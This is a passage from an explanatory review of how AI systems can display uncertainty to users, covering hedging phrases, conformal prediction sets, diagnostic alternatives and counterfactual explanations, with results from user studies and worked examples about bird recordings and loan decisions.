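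The misplaced hedges appear to have led people to reject right moves. People accepted the 13 right moves that had a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw only the description. They accepted wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often than the description-only group did (62% and 56%). That difference may be chance, but people who have seen hedges on some of an AI's results may take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

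Models can often separate their right answers from their wrong ones better than GPT-4.1 did on these moves, where its AUROC was 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and reports AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at these values, the certainty of right and wrong answers overlaps a lot. In one of the paper's examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its right ones. If the model showed its doubts instead, a user would have to question more than half of the right answers to get the same protection.

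People also weigh a system's answer against their own certainty. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, then saw an AI's answers, and then explanations. They were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw its answers and was 48.8% after the explanations, although the explanations made them more confident. If the AI did as well on these questions as its record suggested, participants would have scored far higher by accepting all its answers. For each extra point of confidence in their own first answer, the odds that they adopted a conflicting answer from the AI fell by 42%. The study was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

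### Numbers, words and pictures

A common objection to displaying certainty is that people misread it. Everyday phrases do have effects that their literal meaning would not predict. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer (%) |
|---|---|
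| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4 |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4 |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52 |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68 |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88 |
| "I am certain it's" | 96 |

A model that is 95% certain could truthfully say that it was not 100% sure, and almost nobody would rely on its answer. "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean much the same, yet the share of people who relied on the answer was 16 percentage points higher for "fairly sure". This gap may be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of four, which would fit 25 people judging each phrase. If so, only four more people relied on "fairly sure" than on "pretty sure".

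Numbers avoid this ambiguity but can be hard to use. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy wrote "8 times out of 10" instead of "80%" because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They warn that a number may still mean little to some people, especially in complex tasks. Pictures can show which parts of a result are uncertain. Some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants used the shaded words as a guide to what needed checking, but others were much less positive about them. None of these experiments presented the same certainty as a number, a phrase and a picture, so a designer can't use them to choose between the three.

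Choosing phrases to match the model's certainty can reduce misreading. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the certainty of three language models with how likely readers thought the models' answers were to be right. When readers saw the models' usual explanations, their estimates were less well calibrated than the models' own figures. The study then tested explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty. Selecting the explanation that fitted the model's figure for each answer reduced the difference in calibration for all three models, and readers' estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones better. This selection took place during the analysis, so no reader used a system that adjusted its wording. The study also measured beliefs rather than decisions.

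People may also learn to allow for certainty figures that are wrong. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people adjusted to an AI's miscalibrated certainty through repeated experience. Its model of this learning has two parts. *Baseline trust* is how much a person believes the AI in general, and *confidence sensitivity* is how strongly that belief rises and falls with the figure.

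If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time and answers marked 60% are right 40% of the time, a user can correct both figures by trusting every answer less by the same amount. If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time but answers marked 60% are right 60% of the time, she should instead react less to the difference between the two figures.

This kind of learning requires people to find out which answers were wrong. The volunteer finds out when she plays a doubtful clip, but not when she accepts one marked 98% without listening. If the software is overconfident only at the top of its scale, she won't learn this from experience unless she also plays a few high-scoring clips at random, including those she would accept under the cost rule.

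### Do low figures drive people away?

Some of the IBM designers feared that showing uncertainty would put users off, and the 2024 experiment partly supports them. First-person hedges, which improved accuracy the most, also made people less willing to trust and use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a scale up to 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. One participant found the system too "non-committal" to trust. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness, which averaged 3.36.

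Losing some trust is reasonable when half the answers are wrong. But showing uncertainty does not always lower people's opinion of a system. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, none of the displays clearly changed people's overall trust in the system or their confidence in its answers. Two of them, the diagram and the single bar, made people less confident in their own answers.

Needless warnings can also lead users to reject right answers. In the puzzle study, people accepted 60% of right moves with the model's own hedges and 79% with a description alone. Poor targeting caused the drop, since well-placed hedges with the same wording left acceptance of right moves at 74%. Microsoft warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's intended users. These experiments were too short to show whether people would stop using a system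 that often expressed doubt.

### Does a figure replace checking?

A more serious worry is that people will read the certainty figure and stop looking for evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) explains why this is hard to judge from past research. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. A person may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. All 18 studies in the paper's summary table examined reliance, but only six examined checking.

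In the 2024 experiment, hedged answers seemed to encourage checking. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also reported using the AI's answer less often when it was hedged (57% compared with 73%). However, overall use of outside sources did not clearly differ between the groups that saw hedges and those that did not.

Villavicencio and colleagues recorded what people did as well as what they reported. People who saw the diagram of arguments clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw only the answer. They searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% for the answer-only group. The paper gives lower click rates for the diagram group elsewhere, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Neither the shaded words nor the single bar clearly reduced clicks or searches.

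People who saw the diagram searched less often, but the searches they skipped were mostly for right answers. They searched for 34% of wrong answers and only 16% of right ones. Without a display, people did not search clearly more often when the answer was wrong. The diagram may therefore have helped people choose what to check, which is how the volunteer is supposed to use certainty. Even so, those who saw it accepted as many wrong answers as those who did not. A search does not always reveal an error, especially on a difficult medical question. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

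Explanations may discourage checking more than a certainty figure does. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people judged eight claims with the help of an AI system that gave a verdict, a numerical certainty and two documents as evidence. Some also received an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the system was uncertain. People in every group used the documents, but those given an explanation used them less often. Everyone saw a certainty figure, so the study can't show how the figure affected checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Someone who reads the explanation instead of the documents may therefore miss an error in the verdict.

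Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when the answers come with sources, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They also describe a study in which the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information looks more promising, because people were better at catching errors across three kinds of task when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail.

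Unlike certainty figures, sources make results quicker to check. If the software placed a reference recording beside each clip and cut the volunteer's check from 5 minutes to 2, it would be worth her time to play every clip with a certainty below 98%, instead of 95%, including many that she previously had good reason to accept without listening.

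## How can a system show the other answers it might have given?

A reference recording speeds up a check only if the volunteer knows which sounds to compare. The simplest way to tell her is to show a *ranked list* of the highest-scoring answers, in order. The bird app Merlin shows one.

Ranked lists usually have a fixed length, which is too long for easy cases and too short for hard ones. If the marsh software gives "bittern" 98%, two more names only distract. If it spreads its probability over nine sounds, a list of three leaves out six. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found both problems when they listed ten possible names for each photograph. For 40 photographs that were easy for their model, the first name was always right, so the other nine were always wrong. For ten of the hardest photographs,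 only two of the lists contained the right name.

### Setting the length with checked examples

*Conformal prediction* produces prediction sets whose length varies from case to case. Suppose an engineer wants 90% of the sets to contain the right answer and has 99 clips that people have labelled and that the model did not train on. For each clip, she computes

score = 1 − probability given to the true answer.

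Each clip's score is 1 minus the probability the software gave its true answer, so a clip whose true answer got 95% scores 0.05, and one whose true answer got 10% scores 0.90. The developer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that score is 0.80, the software lists every answer for a new clip that scores 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%.

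The clip with probabilities of 63% for a bittern, 23% for wind and 14% for a dog then gets a set of two, bittern and wind. Their probabilities add up to only 86%, but the 90% rate comes from the checked clips, not from this sum. If the software is overconfident, some true answers among the 99 clips will have low probabilities, and these lower the cut-off until the sets include enough true answers.

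The method works because, if the new clip is like the 99 others, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the engineer's cut-off, so the true answer is on the list. This holds for any model, whether or not its probabilities are calibrated. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call the key assumption exchangeability, which means that shuffling the checked clips and the new one would make no statistical difference.

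A higher target gives longer lists. For 95%, the engineer would take the 95th score. If that score were 0.88, the cut-off would be a probability of 12%, and the list would also include the dog.

The scoring rule also affects how many answers are listed. A cut-off of 20% never allows more than five. If a clip has a bittern at 60% and eight other answers at 5% each, the cut-off lists only the bittern, even though the answer is very uncertain. Another rule adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one, so that the length of the list better reflects how hard the case is.

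### What the 90% promises

The 90% is an average over many clips like the checked ones. It is not the chance that the volunteer's particular list contains the right answer, although Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that describe the method as giving "personalized" uncertainty. The actual rate also depends on which 99 clips the engineer happened to check. It is typically about 3 percentage points above or below 90%, and checking four times as many clips would halve that difference.

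As with calibration, a good average can hide poor results for one group. In the marsh, 200 of the 10,000 clips contain a bittern. If the lists include the right answer for 91% of the other 9,800 clips (8,918) but only 41% of the bittern clips (82), the overall rate is exactly 90%, even though the lists miss the bittern in 118 clips. With enough checked examples of each group, an engineer can aim for 90% within each group instead.

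*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examines this problem with two simulated users. An expert picks the right answer whenever the set contains it, while a guesser picks from the set at random. When the right answer is in the set, the expert does as well with seven options as with two, but the guesser's chance of picking it falls from one in two to one in seven. One change to the usual method raised these users' accuracy for the categories where it was lowest and reduced it only slightly where it was highest. Real users probably fall between the two, so the simulation doesn't show how long a list people can handle.

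The 90% may no longer hold when new clips differ from the checked ones, for example if they come from a marsh where bitterns are rarer. Engineers can correct for a difference they know about. They can also keep adjusting the cut-off in response to errors, but only if somebody finds out which lists were wrong.

### Trials with sets, lists and single answers

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested prediction sets on 450 people recruited online. Each person either named an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, chose the emotion in an online comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third of them had no help, a third always saw three suggestions, and a third saw a prediction set. The prediction sets and the lists of three contained the right answer about equally often.

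On all three tasks, people given prediction sets were more accurate than people given three suggestions (59.1% versus 55.4% on the emotion task). Prediction sets also clearly improved accuracy over no help on every task, while three suggestions did so on only two. The effect on speed was less consistent. Prediction sets clearly saved time in the task about names, but people judging emotions were fastest with no help.

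Sets with a single name helped most. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with sets that averaged 2.77 names instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. For any given set size, people did about as well as before, but fewer sets had only one name. A user who sees a single name can infer that the model is fairly certain, so part of the benefit may come from information that a certainty figure would also give.

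The three suggestions had no percentages and were not in the model's order, so this trial does not show that a prediction set works better than a ranked list. The prediction sets were also unordered, which may have made people somewhat less accurate. In the emotion task, the model's first answer was right 67.2% of the time, but people could not see which of the listed emotions it was. The screen also told them there was a 92% probability that the answer was among those listed, which treats an average across cases as the probability for a single case.

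Zhang and colleagues asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 names. One group had no AI, a second saw the model's first answer, and a third saw its ten best answers with percentages. The fourth group saw prediction sets with a 95% target, which listed names from most to least likely, without percentages.

Overall, the groups were right 41%, 63%, 64% and 66% of the time. The results for each kind of photograph are more informative, because the researchers chose the mix and altered 12 of each person's 16 photographs with effects such as blur, snow and frost.

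| Photographs | One answer (% right) | Ten ranked answers (% right) | Prediction set (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, unaltered, sets of about 8 names | 55.6 | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| Easy, altered, sets of about 5 or 28 names | 89.6 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Hard, altered, sets of about 30 names | 16.9 | 36.3 | 45.1 |
| Hard, altered, sets of about 91 names | 40.9 | 30.1 | 51.1 |

For the easy photographs in the table, all three displays showed the right name, yet people shown prediction sets did worst. The length of the sets probably doesn't fully explain this, because half of these photographs had sets of only about five names. Without percentages, the first name may have looked no more likely than the rest.

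Prediction sets did best on the hard photographs, but the longest sets were no better than having no AI. On the photographs whose sets had about 91 names, people with no AI were right 52.2% of the time. On the hard unaltered photographs, people were right 52.8% of the time with sets of about 52 names and 74.2% of the time with sets of about eight. The photographs with longer sets were also harder, so the difference is not all due to length.

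People took slightly longer with ten answers or a prediction set than with one answer or none. About 39% said they looked at the set's suggestions first and then judged them, while 23% said they formed their own idea and then looked for it in the set.

Hullman and colleagues point out that no single way of using a set is best, because the set doesn't show which of its answers are more credible. Only a user who wants to avoid the worst outcome has a clear rule, which is to treat every answer in the set as possible and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. If the set is "bittern or wind", that user would stop cutting the reeds, since losing a day's work is better than destroying a nest. A user with other aims also needs the probabilities.

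### Making people choose from the set

Some designs require the user to pick an answer from the set the system offers. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large experiment in which people restricted to the set did better than people who could also choose an answer outside it. They were also more likely to be right when the set was smaller.

Requiring people to choose from the set keeps them from rejecting a good set, but it also means they can't correct a bad one. Suppose that 10 of 100 sets leave out the right answer, and that the volunteer would have recognised the sound in six of those 10 clips by herself. If she must choose from the sets, she gets those six wrong, so the restriction improves her overall accuracy only if it adds more than six right answers on the other 90 clips.

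*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls such losses counterfactual harm and presents a way to keep the harm below a rate that the designer chooses. Tests on real people's answers from two earlier studies showed a trade-off between less harm and higher accuracy. A designer may still accept lower accuracy, because an expert who had the right answer but could not enter it has good reason to object.

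Cresswell and colleagues let people choose any answer, including one outside the prediction set. People judging emotions did so 8% of the time, which matched the error rate the researchers had told them to expect from the sets. This is encouraging, but the matching rates do not show that people chose outside answers when the sets were actually wrong.

### Other possible diagnoses

The two 2024 trials tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, whereas physicians already work with alternatives. They call a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms a *differential diagnosis*. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 39 physicians who send patients for chest X-rays and 38 radiologists who interpret the images. Eighteen of the 77 mentioned giving more differential diagnoses as a way to explain an X-ray result. The question covered X-ray results in general,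 including those from human radiologists, and the most common answer was comparison with other images of the same patient.

The researchers then built a prototype, also called CheXplain, around an AI that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays. The prototype linked these signs to possible diagnoses. Fluid around the lungs, for example, may suggest heart failure or a disease of the sac around the heart. Such diagnoses are alternative answers when a physician asks what caused a sign. The signs themselves are not alternatives to each other, because several can be present at once.

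Four physicians and two medical students tried the prototype and often found the diagnoses less helpful than its other features. They preferred comparisons with other X-rays, such as a row of images showing the same sign, ordered by the AI's probability. One participant thought that reaching a diagnosis was more complicated than the prototype made it seem. However, the researchers had written the diagnoses by hand from medical guidelines, so the test provides little evidence about how physicians would respond to alternatives that an AI had scored for a particular patient.

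In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians at two German hospitals about ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had experienced an epileptic seizure, a fainting episode or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. The physicians made their own diagnosis, explained it in writing, and then rated software-generated explanations, including one that gave two findings in favour of the diagnosis and another that gave two findings against each of the other diagnoses.

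The physicians found the explanations that ruled out other diagnoses less plausible and harder to understand than those that supported the diagnosis. Yet ruling out other diagnoses was the second most common pattern in their own explanations, after describing the case as typical.

In interviews, they said they had learned nothing about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. They also disliked seeing the same types of explanation for every patient, however clear or ambiguous the case. When they wrote explanations themselves, they often combined the two approaches, for example by noting that the patient's history was typical and that nothing pointed to another diagnosis.

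The choice of cases may have contributed to the low ratings. All eight physicians agreed on the correct diagnosis for eight of the ten patients, and ruling out a diagnosis that nobody suspects adds little. With so few physicians and one fixed wording for each type, the ratings are weak evidence against showing alternatives at all. A prediction set, which the study did not test, might address the complaint about sameness by showing one diagnosis in a clear case and two or three in a doubtful one, with the evidence against each.

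Counting right answers may also undervalue alternatives in medicine. Hullman and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which clinicians said they would use prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. A doctor who sees melanoma listed after psoriasis may be right to refer the patient to a specialist even if psoriasis is more likely. An experiment that counts only correct diagnoses would not count that referral as a benefit of the list.

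But a list with a cut-off of 20% would leave out a melanoma with a probability of 5%. By the cost rule, that patient needs a further check if missing the melanoma would be more than 20 times as bad as doing the check. A list for diagnosis may therefore need a much lower cut-off for dangerous conditions than for harmless ones.

### Several answers from a language model

A multiple-choice question gives a language model a fixed list of answers, so an engineer can use conformal prediction as described above. An open question has no such list, so a program has to ask the model several times, collect the answers and work out which of them are the same.

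Answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" four times, "myocardial infarction" three times and "heart failure" three times. A program that compares only the words would report three answers, with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. But the first two are names for the same condition, so there are two answers, with shares of 70% and 30%. A patient who saw all three listed would think the model was more uncertain than it was.

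For semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues group two answers if each implies the other, and this rule also works for this example. The program could then show one answer from each group with its count, such as "heart attack (7 of 10)" and "heart failure (3 of 10)".

The rule is less helpful when one answer is more precise than another. "On 3 April" implies "in April", but not the other way round, so the rule puts them in separate groups although they don't conflict. A display could show the exact date as a detail under the month. Longer answers may agree only in part. For example, two patient summaries may give the same diagnosis but different doses of a drug. The program would have to split each summary into claims, group the claims, and show where the summaries disagree.

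The counts show how often the model gives an answer, which may differ from how often that answer is right. An engineer could apply conformal prediction to the shares, using 99 questions with known answers. But a question scores 1 if the right answer never appears in the model's ten attempts. If this happens for ten or more of the 99 questions, the 90th-lowest score is also 1, and lists made from the model's attempts can't include the right answer 90% of the time. If all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, the reader sees no alternatives.

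*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives some idea of how people respond to more than one answer. In its experiment, people with three AI advisers were right more often than people with one on a task about income (73.7% versus 70.6%) and on a task about dating (medians of about 68% versus 64%). On a third task, about reoffending, the number of advisers made no clear difference. Having more advisers did not consistently make people rely more on the AI.

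Seeing several answers therefore need not confuse people, though the gains were small. The result may not apply to ten attempts by one model, because these are likely to share the same mistakes. Readers who treat "7 of 10" attempts as votes from independent advisers would trust the answer too much.

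## What would have had to be different for the result to change?

A refused loan applicant needs a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how her application would have had to differ to be approved. An alternative result with its count, such as the diagnosis "heart failure (3 of 10)", is little help in a case like hers.

People often ask what would have had to be different by asking "why". "Why did you refuse me?" usually means "Why did you refuse me instead of approving me?" *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) takes up Tim Miller's recommendation, drawn from philosophy, cognitive science and social psychology, that explanations should be *contrastive*, meaning that they should let a person compare the actual case with one that would have turned out differently.

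The right explanation depends on which alternative the result is compared with. Suppose the marsh software labels a clip "bittern". A loud, low sound in the clip explains why the label isn't "no bird", but not why it isn't "wind", which can also be loud and low. For that, the volunteer needs a feature that distinguishes bitterns from wind, such as booming at regular intervals.

Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared explanations of why a system did something with explanations of why it did not do something else in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). They showed more than 200 people examples of a system at work, with various explanations, and then tested how well people understood it. The "why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust, while the "why not" explanations led to poorer understanding, although people still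 performed adequately. This is a little surprising, because people ask "why not" without prompting. But a reason why something did not happen may not show what would have made it happen, which a counterfactual explanation adds.

### The smallest change that reverses a result

Researchers usually define a counterfactual explanation as the answer to a search problem:

*x*′ = arg min *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′.

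Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is a changed input, and *f*(*x*′) is the output of the model *f* for the changed input. The wanted output is *y*′, and *d* measures how far apart two inputs are. "Arg min" means the input for which that distance is smallest. Of all the inputs that would produce the wanted output, the search picks the one closest to the original. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1973 about the closest possible world in which something is different.

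Suppose a bank grants a loan when

−3 + 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments ≥ 0,

with income in thousands a year. An applicant has an income of 50 and one missed payment.

| Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | −1.3 | Refusal |
| 50 | 0 | −0.5 | Refusal |
| 76 | 1 | 0 | Loan |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | Loan |

An income of 76 would have reversed the decision, as would an income of 60 with no missed payment, so neither is the single reason for the refusal. Having no missed payment would not have been enough on its own.

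Somebody has to decide how to measure distance before the formula can be used to choose between them. Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which divides each change by the range of that input in the data and then averages the results. Suppose the bank's customers have incomes from 0 to 200 thousand and between 0 and 10 missed payments. The distance to the first alternative is (26 ÷ 200 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.065, and the distance to the second is (10 ÷ 200 + 1 ÷ 10) ÷ 2 = 0.075, so the higher income alone is the smaller change. If the richest customer earned only 100 thousand, the distances would be 0.13 and 0.10, and the second alternative would be the smaller change. What the bank tells the applicant would then depend on its other customers, even though she and the bank's rule are the same in both cases, and it is hard to see why it should.

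The better choice depends on her circumstances. If she expects a promotion, she may want to hear about the income of 76. If the missed payment will soon drop off her credit record, the income of 60 is more useful. A bank that doesn't know which applies could show both.

### What makes a counterfactual useful

An income of 500 would also have secured the loan, but she would learn almost nothing from that about the bank's cutoff. This is why the formula is designed to find a small change.

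The changed input should also be plausible. A search that treats every input as independent might suggest that a 22-year-old applicant needs 20 years of work experience. The smallest change isn't always the one that makes most sense to people. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) cites two user studies from 2023 in which people edited images that a program had misclassified. They tended to make larger and more meaningful changes than the computational methods, which favoured minimal ones.

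If the explanation is meant to help someone get a different result, the change it describes must also be one that person can make. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, whom a model rates as being at high risk of heart disease. A doctor can act on the explanation that the model would have rated him as low risk if his pressure had been 110. It might be equally true that the model would have rated him as low risk if he were 40, but he can't change his age.

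A person who wants to challenge a decision may need to know what would have changed it, even if they couldn't have made that change themselves. For example, if the bank's model refused a woman's application but would have approved the same application from a man, she would want to know that, even though she can't act on it by changing her application.

### Changing the score and changing the world

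A counterfactual explanation describes how the model would respond to a different input. Changing the same thing in real life may not have the effect the person wants.

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in work with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado. They decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate, and usually discuss each one for five to ten minutes. A model used 461 pieces of information to give each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

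The screeners wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk. They couldn't find this out from the model, because it had learned which facts tend to go with removal, not which facts cause it. For example, "With fewer past reports, the score would have been lower" may be a correct counterfactual explanation, but persuading the neighbours to stop reporting would not make the child any safer.

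The loan applicant has less reason to worry about this difference because she wants the bank to decide differently, and the model makes that decision. The screeners wanted the child's life to improve, but their model only predicts one thing that might happen in it.

Zytek and colleagues built a "sandbox" in which a screener could change up to four facts about a case and see the new score. A table beside it showed how the score would change if each yes-or-no fact were reversed. Screeners worried that people would mistake this for advice or for evidence of what causes harm. They thought the sandbox might suit supervisors reviewing past decisions better than screeners making new ones.

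The sandbox also showed how easily a search can produce implausible inputs. The model stored a child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups, so a user could change one without the other. One participant wasn't sure whether the linked entries would change automatically. The researchers later combined the two entries.

### Comparisons with other explanations

In a trial with 13 screeners, Zytek and colleagues compared the sandbox with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered the score. The screeners found the list helpful in 92% of 73 case reviews and the sandbox in 16%. Among 12 data scientists and social scientists without screening experience, the figures were 91% and 23%.

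This is a large difference, but the comparison was not quite even. People saw the list first, and a sandbox helps only someone who already has a what-if question. Screeners are also used to deciding quickly. The trial recorded which displays people found helpful, but not whether they made better decisions. The case details were synthetic, so there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with.

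Both this trial and the 2009 experiment support telling people what contributed to a result. However, the participants in both were trying to understand a system or judge a case. Neither study tested people like the loan applicant, who want to overturn a result. They most need to know what would have changed it, and a list of contributions doesn't tell them that.

Zytek and colleagues also report that what-if explanations made participants more likely to think they were learning about causes in the real world. They did not measure how often this happened, and they call for further studies.

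People might also read too much into what a counterfactual explanation leaves out. Suppose the bank tells the applicant only that an income of 76 thousand would have been enough. She could reasonably conclude that her missed payment didn't count, although it raised the income she needed by 16 thousand. She might also take the figure as a promise. If she misses another payment before she applies again, she will need an income of 92 thousand, and if the bank has retrained its model, the old figure may no longer apply. Showing her the second alternative too would at least reveal that missed payments matter.

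### Asking what would have prevented an error

Engineers can use the same kind of question to investigate a mistake. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, studied a model that forecast monthly sales for shops belonging to Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer. They called an error large if it was greater than

*Q*₃ + 1.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁),

where a quarter of all errors are smaller than *Q*₁ and a quarter are larger than *Q*₃. About 4% of the forecasts had large errors.

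The researchers first tried LIME, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. Its lists of important inputs were nearly the same for good and bad forecasts. Advertising costs, for instance, had a share of 18.8% in the lists for large errors and 18.7% in the others. The researchers needed to explain why the model had made a large error instead of a reasonable forecast, and an input that matters equally to both can't explain the difference.

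Their own method starts from a forecast with a large error and uses LIME to choose the five most important inputs. It replaces one of these with a random value from the range usual among reasonable forecasts and runs the model again. If the new forecast is close enough to the shop's actual sales, the method keeps the changed version. It does this 10,000 times for each input. The "reasonable range" for an input is its average across the kept versions, plus or minus one standard deviation. The method also reports whether forecast sales rise or fall as the input increases.

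One of the paper's examples concerns a shop whose inputs were all above their ranges.

| Input | Value for the shop | Range for a reasonable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140 to 6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290 to 15,322 |
| Transactions | 97,332 | 51,219 to 75,600 |
| Employees | 226 | 95 to 153 |
| Floor area | 2,014 | 972 to 1,725 |

The shop looks unusually large, so an engineer might check how many shops of this size were in the training data. Like the sandbox, the table describes only the model, so it doesn't justify dismissing 73 employees.

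Unusual values don't prove that the engineer has found the cause. All five inputs were outside their ranges for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the reasonable forecasts. Since reasonable forecasts are far more common, only about one in 13 forecasts with five unusual inputs had a large error. The method also requires the actual sales figures, so it can only explain an error after it has happened.

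Lucic and colleagues tested the explanations on 75 people from the company and the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw explanations had to say whether two forecasts would have large errors, and 84% got each one right. When asked how to change the inputs of a third forecast to avoid a large error, 75% answered correctly. The 44 also agreed more strongly than the other 31 that they understood why the model made large errors. The two groups did not clearly differ in their trust in the model or willingness to use it.

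The 31 people in the comparison group saw no explanation and did not answer the same test questions, so the accuracy figures have no baseline. The researchers had wanted to give this group LIME's explanations, but trial users from the company could not understand the questions about errors when using them. The study therefore does not compare the method with another, and the researchers did not use the method's explanations to improve the model. The study shows that people could read the tables, a necessary first step, but not that the tables help anyone repair a model.

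### Editing inputs to find a false clue

An engineer who suspects a particular cause can edit the input and see whether the result changes. Suppose the bittern recordings used for training also contained frogs, and the engineer suspects the software is responding to the frogs. She prepares four versions of each test clip, with both animals, only the bittern, only the frogs, and neither, and averages the bittern scores for each version.

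| | With frogs | Without frogs |
|---|---|---|
| With a bittern | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Without a bittern | 0.80 | 0.05 |

In these invented figures, removing the frogs from the bittern clips lowers the average score by 0.60, while removing the bittern and leaving the frogs lowers it by only 0.15. The software therefore relies mostly on the frogs, even though it answers correctly for ordinary bittern clips. A test set in which bitterns and frogs always occurred together would not reveal this.

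Removing the frogs from the recording can mislead her, because the filter may also damage the bittern's call or leave an unnatural silence, and either could lower the score. She can check by removing another sound, such as crickets, with the same filter. If the score falls just as far, the filtering may have caused the drop, rather than the absence of frogs.

Researchers can look for discrimination in the same way. DiscrimEval, one of the test sets that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used, contains 70 invented decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. For each decision, it varies the person's gender, race and age and keeps everything else the same.

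### Do language models report correctly what would change their answers?

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer, and it will usually give a plausible explanation. Researchers can check the explanation by entering the changed input in a new conversation and comparing the model's answer with the one it predicted.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics problem about a box of sweets. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered that the box weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26 when it tried to solve it.

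They tested seven models on six datasets, covering sentiment, logic, mathematics and decisions about people. The revised inputs produced the intended answer in most cases, but on mathematics the success rate was below 10% for most models. It rose considerably when the models could still see the earlier conversation. A model that can see which answer it is supposed to give may simply give it, so asking "And would you then have said yes?" in the same chat is not a proper test.

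A revision that reverses the model's answer can still be uninformative. Mayne and colleagues measured this with three simple tasks, where a model judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four inputs, so the researchers could collect the model's answer for every possible combination, about 1,600 to 1,920 per task. They could then find the smallest change that would have reversed each answer and compare it with the change the model suggested.

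When seven models suggested changes without further instructions, an average of 97% of their changes on the income task worked, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. This is like telling the loan applicant that she would have succeeded with an income of 500. To make a house cost more than $1.5 million, for example, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest allowed value for every input in 46% of cases: four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

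When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often suggested one too small to reverse the answer. On the income task, only 36% of their suggestions now reversed it. A bank using such a model might tell the applicant that an income of 55 would have been enough, then refuse her again when she had it. Even with this instruction, no model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

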